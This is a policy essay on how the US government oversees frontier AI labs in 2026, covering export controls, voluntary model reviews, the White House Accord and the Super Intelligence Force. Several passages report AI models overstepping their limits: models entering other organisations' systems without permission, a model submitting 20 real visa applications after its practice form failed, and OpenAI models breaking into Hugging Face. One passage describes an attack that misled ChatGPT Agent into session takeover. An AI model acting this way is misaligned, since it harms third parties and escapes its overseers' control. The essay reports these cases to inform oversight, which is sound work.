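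American policy soon gave this fear some support. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and explicitly ruled out licensing, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. By the end of the month, the administration had restricted access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the order really created a licensing system. The restriction on Fable was temporary, however.

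China's registry of algorithms began as a light requirement that applied after release, according to the James Madison Institute. Regulators then began to withhold approval until models satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values".

Yet governments do sometimes give up controls. Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office. Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. President Jimmy Carter chose the economist Alfred Kahn to lead it. Kahn concluded that the board was protecting airlines at passengers' expense and helped to dismantle it. Even a regulator captured by its industry can therefore be abolished, though this one lasted about 40 years.

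The journalist Jeremy Kahn thinks Sacks presents a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. But a food inspector applies published standards to thousands of restaurants and has little reason to favour one. An AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies whose products can express political opinions. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an agency modelled on the medicines regulator would probably punish companies out of political favour.

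Amodei says that Anthropic's proposals often exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions protect startups from the cost of compliance but do not address Sacks's point about open models made by large companies.

The warnings about China also conflict. If Chinese approval amounts to licensing, Sacks is wrong to suggest that China will not impose such constraints on itself, and those constraints have not stopped Chinese companies from producing many notable models. Sacks could reply that China mainly censors the model output that the public sees, which need not delay training or military use. In that case, how much American regulation put the United States at a disadvantage would depend on what officials examined and at what stage.

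### Chips and atomic bombs

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually conclude that the state should control who has it. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang called such comparisons "stupid" in a talk at Stanford University, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He argued that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips used for both video games and AI, and that he recommends them to his own children but wouldn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

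A good argument against a state monopoly is that AI has customers in almost every industry, and the state would have to guess what all of them need. Atomic bombs do not raise this problem, because governments are the only customers, and a government that builds its own does not have to find out what anyone else wants.

The argument is weaker against export controls. A single graphics card is harmless, but the largest training runs use specialised chips in enormous numbers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Huang that compute is like enriched uranium, which has peaceful uses but which states do not export freely. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a million copies of it are more dangerous than a thousand, and running a million takes many more chips.

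Huang called this "a lousy analogy". He argued that China can make AI chips itself, and that the same reasoning would justify restricting memory chips or even electricity. He would rely on talks with China to prevent misuse. Patel replied that the United States already restricts exports of chipmaking equipment, and that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better.

Much therefore depends on how much restrictions delay a rival, and the comparison with bombs does not show this. Huang also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia has lost much of its share of the Chinese market. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in chip sales.

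### What companies still need from the state

Private developers still need a great deal of government help. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. It said that overlapping federal, state and local permits delay construction for years.

The Action Plan, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), offers help with power and much else. Some of this help comes through general rules, and some depends on which companies officials choose.

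| Area | What the plan proposes | Officials' power to favour one company |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Exempt data centre projects that normally have no significant environmental effect from full review | Low, if the exemption covers every qualifying project |
| Power | Keep existing power plants running and connect reliable new ones faster | Moderate, since some projects will get power before others |
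| Land | Offer federal land for data centres and their power plants | High |
| Government purchases | Let agencies choose among several models, but buy only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias" | High |
| Exports | Select groups of companies to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with diplomatic and financial support | High |
| Emergencies | Arrange priority access to computing for the military | Low in peacetime, high in a major war |

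Supporters do not count this help as management because companies still choose their research, products and release dates. The plan says the decision to release an open or closed model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Sacks makes a similar distinction, opposing a bailout but supporting making permits and power generation easier.

But officials can influence these choices without giving orders. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year, including $3 billion from government contracts and $30 billion from abroad. Refusing a government demand would cost it 5% of its revenue if it lost only the contracts, but 55% if officials also blocked all its foreign sales. They could also delay the permit for its next data centre. The government can therefore have much more power over a company than its share of the company's sales suggests.

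Some companies already depend on officials in these ways. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has access to Trump that a smaller chipmaker could not expect. According to TechSpot, Huang has met Trump, reportedly to discuss chip export controls. In *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026), he says that the president calls him in the middle of the night.

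The condition on bias shows the problem most clearly. Sacks warns that a "central government AI" could enforce ideological conformity and rewrite history, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Yet under the plan he signed, officials would judge whether a company's model is politically neutral before buying it. A company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all its customers to keep one government contract.

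The market is competitive, because companies set their own prices and can lose customers to rivals. But it is not free in Thierer's sense, which requires companies to try to please customers instead of officials. He would reduce officials' discretion through general rules and an end to government shareholdings. That could work for permits and taxes, but it is harder for exports, because officials have to judge particular buyers, often using secret intelligence. Supporters of private development also disagree about exports. The Action Plan would tighten chip controls, and Huang would loosen them.

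For a country without frontier labs, leaving development to private companies means relying on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Kahn reports that after the American restriction on Fable, the British government began to assess the damage it would suffer if it lost access to leading models. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI. Huang urges countries to build their own AI infrastructure, which would also bring Nvidia more customers. Open models offer cheaper protection because nobody, including a foreign government, can withdraw them once they are released, though this also makes them hard to regulate.

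## The case for private development under government supervision

Officials already influence AI companies through permits, purchases and export deals. Advocates of supervision would turn part of that influence into a defined role. Companies would keep their owners, staff and profits, while the state would learn what they are building, test it and sometimes restrict who may use it.

Testing usually starts when a company gives government evaluators early access to a model, sometimes without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. The evaluators set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. The company fixes what it can and decides whether to release the model. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce,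 had found two new security flaws while testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these with a trick for misleading the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI's own customers were at risk, so the company had good reason to act. Supervision is harder when a test reveals a danger mainly to other people, or one that the company can remove only by withdrawing the model. In those cases, somebody needs the power to stop the company from offering the model. The case for supervision depends on whether a government can have that power, and use it well, without running the company.

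### Soft nationalisation

Proponents of the soft nationalisation thesis expect the US government to gain control of frontier labs by adding one measure after another as security worries grow, with full ownership as a last resort. They were responding to forecasts of a new Manhattan Project, such as the one in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

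Government supervision could range from light to heavy. Officials might begin by requiring accident reports, then station permanent inspectors in the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Identity checks on customers could develop into government approval of large contracts. At the heavy end, the government could choose a company's directors and executives, as the US government did in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Private investors still held shares in both companies but no longer controlled either one.

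Proponents think a full government takeover is unlikely for three reasons. American policymakers tend to believe that competition speeds up research, and would fear losing the country's lead. A takeover would also be very expensive and disruptive, because some leading labs belong to much larger companies. The government could not easily separate Google's AI research from its search engine and cloud business, for example. Finally, officials can probably get what they want from the labs with lighter measures.

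The argument that lighter measures will be enough matters most, because a serious crisis could change officials' views on competition and make a high price seem acceptable. The argument is convincing if the government mainly wants secure weights, tested models and first use of new capabilities. It is less convincing if the government wants to choose the direction of research or put all the country's compute into one project, since inspectors and use restrictions would achieve neither.

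Defence contractors are the usual example of close government control without ownership. Lockheed Martin belongs to private shareholders, but the government specifies what it builds, vets its staff for secret work and must approve its foreign arms sales. The company accepts this partly because it has few other customers. About 73% of its sales in 2024 were to the US government.

A frontier lab sells to businesses and consumers all over the world, so the government cannot rely on being its main customer to control it. It would need laws or the kinds of indirect pressure described above. The defence industry's history is also a reason to worry about competition. The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that the number of its leading aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. The end of the Cold War caused much of that consolidation, but secret facilities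 and complicated contracts also make it hard for new firms to enter.

### Legal tools and their limits

The US government has several ways to influence labs under existing law. Most were designed for other purposes, and none is a general power to approve AI models.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defence before other orders. The military could use it to get computing capacity ahead of commercial customers. But the regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not normally provide, so the act is a poor tool for making a lab build a new kind of model. It is an even poorer tool for preventing a release, because priority orders are used to make companies supply products.

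The act also lets the government collect information about the industries that defence relies on, and it protects some cooperation between competitors. If the president approves a voluntary agreement for national defence, companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might give labs a legal way to agree on a common pace, which they otherwise find risky, but only if the government wanted them to slow down. Congress must periodically renew most of the act.

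Under export controls, the Department of Commerce can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A January 2025 rule extended these controls to the weights of some of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Export controls do not stop a company from serving American customers. They also generally exempt published information, so they have little effect on open models. It is less clear how they apply when a foreign customer uses a model over the internet without receiving its weights, because older Commerce guidance generally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export.

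The government can use its contracts with AI companies to demand audits, secure facilities or particular rights of use. A company can refuse and lose the business, as Anthropic was willing to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. Contract terms therefore work best on companies that need government money, and these may not be the companies with the most dangerous models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat largely from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use the act to cut off a lab's foreign customers, but would struggle to justify using it to block a purely domestic release.

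In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court limited what a president can do without such laws. During the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to manage the mills for the government. The court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to order the seizure. No law authorised it, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947.

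Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to such cases. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who seized a lab today without a law authorising it would probably lose in court, even during a war. A president who blocked the release of a model would have a better chance if a law on exports or emergencies arguably covered the case. A president who imposed AI licensing by order would be in a weaker position if Congress had already voted against licensing than if it had been silent.

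Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Buying this one lab at that price would take roughly a quarter of the federal government's annual revenue. The government would own a valuable company in return, but the company would lose much of its value if its best researchers left.

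Supervising AI companies is much cheaper for the government than taking them over, because a rule that reduces a company's profits does not usually count as taking its property and so requires no compensation. In a 2002 case about land near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building did not automatically entitle the owners to compensation. A lab whose model the government held back for a few weeks would therefore have a weak claim. It would have a stronger claim if officials leaked its trade secrets, because the court held in 1984, in a case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets given to a regulator can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

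Free speech may set another limit. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that decision for a rehearing that never took place. Whether model weights count as speech is also unsettled.

### American practice since 2023

If the soft nationalisation thesis is correct, government controls on AI companies should accumulate, but in the United States they have not done so steadily. The table shows which obligations companies had at each step and who could stop a release.

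| Step | What bound the companies | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | A duty to report large training runs and test results | The company |
| Testing agreements, from August 2024 | Only what each company had agreed to | The company |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | No rule specific to the model | Anthropic, which limited access itself |
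| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, since its 30-day review is voluntary | Formally, the company |
| Restriction on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The restriction, while it lasted | The government |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | A public promise | The company |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October 2026 | No new legal duty | The company, unless an agency has a power it can use |

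President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second without interruption, would take nearly four months to reach that threshold. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Because a president can cancel an executive order in a day, a government that relies on one can lose this source of information about the industry.

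The testing agreements outlasted the order, even though they were voluntary. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and gave it more of a national-security focus, but kept the testing. Companies had their own reasons to continue, including free expert advice and good relations with the government, a large customer. CAISI could tell a company that a model was dangerous, but it could not delay the model's release.

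### From Mythos to Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview was the first widely discussed case of a leading lab holding back a model because of its hacking ability. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them.

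Supporters of self-regulation can cite Mythos as a success, since Anthropic gave up sales to protect the public without any official ordering it to. But nobody could have made Anthropic do this, or made a less careful company follow its example. Anthropic also chose which organisations got the first chance to protect themselves. That is an odd decision to leave to a private company when power stations and hospitals run vulnerable software.

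The government's next steps were uncertain. In May, the White House cancelled a planned order that included a 90-day review of new models. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary, shortened it to 30 days and ruled out licensing.

A longer review before release reduces a company's income more than it slows its research. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 10%. Waiting 30 days would cost it about $0.5 billion in lost sales, and waiting 90 days about $1.5 billion. During the review, the lab could still use the model internally and work on the next one. The review is therefore unlikely to reduce a country's technical lead by much, although it delays the benefits to everyone else.

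Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The order was only a week old, so a 30-day review begun under it could not have been complete. The government restricted access to Fable 5 before the end of the month.

The restriction was temporary, but it showed that the government could intervene after a release as well as before. This was possible because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Review after release can work for closed models like this one, but any review of open models has to happen before release because nobody can recall them afterward.

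Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that by August the government was developing a process that could affect how companies build and use advanced AI, while keeping many of the details confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for bioweapons skills could help people who want to make such weapons. But if the rules themselves are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies equally.

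### The White House Accord

Accidents during testing then put pressure on the government to do more. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, along with incidents at OpenAI and Meta. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the computing capacity that AI companies rent, did not sign.

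The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
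4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. It created no legal requirements, but its text allows the measures to be made law later. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the same day Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

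The four layers resemble the checks on large American companies' accounts, which also include internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. Those companies also pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a separate body to inspect the auditors and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord includes the four layers but not the inspection body or the criminal penalties.

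Government supervision also leaves open the hard technical question of how to establish that a model will not misbehave. Outside auditors have no method for this as settled as comparing a company's books with its bank statements. They may be able to confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised to run and still not know whether those were the right tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Reports of its membership differ, mostly because some of them name only its leaders. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four officials:

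- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names only Clayton and Ferguson as the task force's heads. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) gives the fullest account, with Clayton as chair and the other three leaders as vice chairs. The Wall Street Journal reported that Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also serve, with Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside advisers. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) mentions Vance and Bessent but not Hegseth. The wider membership is therefore less certain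 than the four leaders.

The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. It can therefore only coordinate the powers that agencies already have. Some of these powers are considerable. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and the Pentagon can change what it buys.

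The Force's leaders want to supervise AI without slowing it down. Its charter directs it to plan for threats from AI while avoiding overregulation and "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. A supervisor whose main task is to keep the country ahead may hesitate to hold back a leading model, especially when the danger is much less certain than the foreign competition.

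The first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The Force then announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this as the Force's first "action".

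At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Adopting the charter started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

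In November, the Force changed its approach and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that reported serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, not a news organisation, but more reliable reporting supports its main point. In December, a White House memo gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*).

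The accord also became a little more definite on 3 December, when the Force's leaders and company executives set deadlines for four of its main goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is still nonbinding, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

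### Is voluntary review too weak?

Critics of voluntary oversight can point to how the public learned about the accidents of 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that the news came from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that models had broken into and the AI companies themselves. No reporting system reliably brought the accidents to light. No one was required to independently investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's limited, voluntary inquiry left important questions open.

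Voluntary reporting is weakest when a company is the only one that knows about an accident. Suppose reporting it would lead to $100 million in penalties, while hiding it would cost $300 million if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding it has an expected cost of only $60 million, so the company would save money by keeping quiet. The government could correct this in either of two ways:

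- Reduce the penalty for reported accidents to below $60 million.
- Raise the penalty for hiding them to above $500 million.

The October warning was meant to deter companies from hiding accidents, but the Force has no power to fine anyone. The later easing of liability, which agencies can carry out under existing law, makes reporting less risky. But a company that expects lenient treatment after an accident has less reason to prevent one. Easing liability also weakens the argument, made by Sacks and others, that liability can replace regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in October the administration itself was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Agencies can relax only their own enforcement, though, so people harmed by AI may still be able to sue.

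American aviation combines voluntary reporting with compulsory investigation. Since the 1970s, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes have usually been able to avoid penalties from the regulator. This leniency does not cover accidents, which a separate federal board investigates whether or not the airline agrees. AI companies are gaining similar leniency, but no equivalent board investigates accidents involving their systems.

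Compulsory rules can also be weak. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, according to GovAI. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model also count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a five-hundredth of what a 30-day delay to a new model would cost the lab in the earlier example.

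Voluntary measures have produced some good results. Labs have let CAISI test their models, and Anthropic held back Mythos and reported its own model's visa applications. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if companies cooperate closely with the government and others.

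But these examples come mostly from companies that wanted to cooperate. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If managers ignore their own staff, they can also ignore an outside evaluator who has no power over them. The charge of weakness is therefore strongest when addressing a serious danger conflicts with a company's interests, which is also when supervision matters most.

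### Is it licensing in disguise?

After the restriction on Fable 5, the Foundation for American Innovation made the opposite criticism, that the voluntary review already works as a licence. Companies can legally refuse the review, but they depend on officials for contracts, permits and access to foreign markets.

The example of the lab that earns $60 billion a year shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose again that it makes $3 billion from government contracts and $30 billion abroad, and that a 30-day review would cost it $0.5 billion. If refusing put only the government contracts at risk, the lab would accept the review if it thought the chance of losing them for a year was above about 17%. If officials could also block its foreign sales, a chance of about 1.5% would be enough, even if nobody made a threat.

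A voluntary review is not necessarily a licence. The pressure to agree to one depends on how much a company has to lose, so a lab with few government contracts and mostly domestic customers could refuse more easily. Officials may also need a company's products too much to punish it for refusing. One temporary restriction, perhaps a response to an unusually capable model, is too little evidence of a permanent system.

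Still, the Fable 5 episode should worry supporters of supervision as well as its opponents. An ordinary licensing law sets out which products need approval, what standards they must meet, how long officials have to decide and how a company can appeal. The review set up in June formally gives officials no power to refuse, so there is little reason for it to include these protections. If officials restrict a model anyway, the company bears the same burden as it would under a licensing law, but without those protections.

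A reckless lab that does not need the government's favour can therefore ignore the arrangement, while a careful lab that does need it may have to obey requests with no legal basis. A narrow law could reduce both problems. It might require tests only for the most capable models, let officials delay a release for a fixed period on specific grounds, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and allow a quick appeal to a court. Sacks could still object that Congress or the regulator could widen the law later. But the events of June 2026 suggest that informal control can grow even without a law.

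The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the European market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the lab in the example, 3% would be $1.8 billion, more than the cost of a 90-day delay. But the Commission cannot prevent an American company from training a model or selling it outside Europe, and the company could respond to strict rules by keeping its best products off the European market.

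## The case for a government-run project or public ownership

Some people want the government to decide what AI labs research and to pool the labs' computing power, neither of which it can do through supervision alone. They fall into two camps. One expects superintelligence soon and thinks that only a state can secure and control it. The other objects to a few companies owning a technology built from everyone's work, and would want public ownership even if superintelligence never came.

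### Aschenbrenner's five premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the security case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud companies and the government, though he does not insist on nationalisation. The venture would deal with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, as Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in its 707 airliner.

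He starts with the military argument that superintelligence would make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The first job would be to defend against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy American nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. If he is right about the technology, the armed forces would have to be closely involved. But they already buy aircraft and missiles from private firms, so military importance alone does not explain why one project would be better than several competing suppliers.

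Espionage is a better reason, and Aschenbrenner thinks it is almost enough by itself. If China can copy the weights, American labs are doing its research for it. He doubts that a private company could keep out a major intelligence service that made theft its top priority. Doing so would require strict vetting, constant monitoring, secure offices and limits on researchers' freedom to leave their jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that American employers generally cannot turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it. A lab therefore could not adopt some of these measures on its own, but the government could impose them on five private labs without merging the labs.

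Merging the labs would still reduce the number of targets for spies. If five labs have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to spies in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 67%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same protection. However, a single project would attract all the spies now spread across five labs, and one theft would reveal everything. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports stronger government protection, considers all the frontier labs "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party and warns that a national project would also be hard to secure. If some of the labs' staff are already spies, moving everyone to one site would give those spies access to the merged project.

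Aschenbrenner's third premise is that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas he says the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. But he says in a footnote that a rogue executive would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, which would weaken the restraints he relies on to control the state.

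Aschenbrenner's fourth premise concerns safety. He fears that no lab will slow down alone, even when AI starts to improve itself, and he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to the next training run because of worrying test results, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights.

Merging the American labs would not remove the pressure in his example, because it comes from abroad. A project with a 12-month lead could delay for three months and still be nine months ahead. If its weights were stolen, its lead might be close to zero, and the same delay would leave it behind. His safety premise therefore depends heavily on his claim that the government could keep the weights secret. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, only that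 startups would do worse.

Finally, Aschenbrenner wants a state that can stabilise the world after superintelligence arrives. The United States would share its peaceful benefits and promise not to use it offensively against countries that joined the arrangement. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. His models are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy. Only governments can make such a bargain, but the technology it covers can be privately owned. American firms were building and running reactors while diplomats negotiated the nuclear treaty.

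Most of these premises justify a particular government power, such as setting security rules, getting first use of a model or ordering a delay, and a government could have all of these powers while the labs stay private. Only a merger of the labs, or something close to it, would put the country's best researchers and chips into one effort under one commander. Combining them is worth the loss of competition if the race is close and winning it is decisive, as Aschenbrenner assumes, but probably not otherwise.

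*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, Aschenbrenner justifies extraordinary measures and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to their own nations. Aschenbrenner could answer that spies will target the labs whatever anyone writes about them. That is a reason to guard the labs, but openly announcing a race for military superiority could still create some of the rivalry the race is supposed to win.

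### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a forecast that a government project will be under way "by late 26/27/28", whether or not it is a good idea. He expects AI to be improving itself rapidly by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

His recommendation depends partly on this forecast. If a project is inevitable, he argues, the government should start early, while it still has time to improve security and choose capable leaders. But if a project is avoidable, starting early could create the project that critics want to prevent, and its supporters would have to show that it is better than supervised private labs.

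By December 2026, several of the warning signs he predicted had appeared. He expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems without human help. Since then, Anthropic has held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI's models have broken into another company. He also expected anxiety in Washington in 2026 or 2027, and the president now has a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence. Some executives expect the government to go much further. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling other executives "we're going to be nationalized" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

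The government project that Aschenbrenner forecast has not appeared. The leading labs have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for AI, and the labs' top researchers have not moved to a government site. Officials have mostly used less drastic measures. In June, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). These events fit the soft nationalisation thesis better than Aschenbrenner's forecast.

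His deadline is still two years away, and he expected the government to act suddenly. He compares AI to Covid, when American officials went from dismissing the danger to shutting down much of the country within weeks. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and American officials for months ignored a British report that a bomb was possible.

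The forecast is also hard to test because he defines the project loosely. If labs that work closely with the Pentagon count as part of the project, the forecast could come true without the government controlling anyone's research. A fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2028, most of the country's leading AI work takes place in one programme that answers to the government.

### The congressional commission's recommendation

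In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Congress created the commission to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American security.

The commission suggested two specific measures:

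- Congress would let the executive branch sign broad contracts, lasting several years, with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.
- The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before other defence orders, which themselves come before commercial ones.

The rating could achieve much of what a takeover would. If a manufacturer makes 100,000 suitable chips a month and the project orders 70,000, everyone else has to share the remaining 30,000. Labs outside the project would soon have trouble keeping up, even without a ban on training models.

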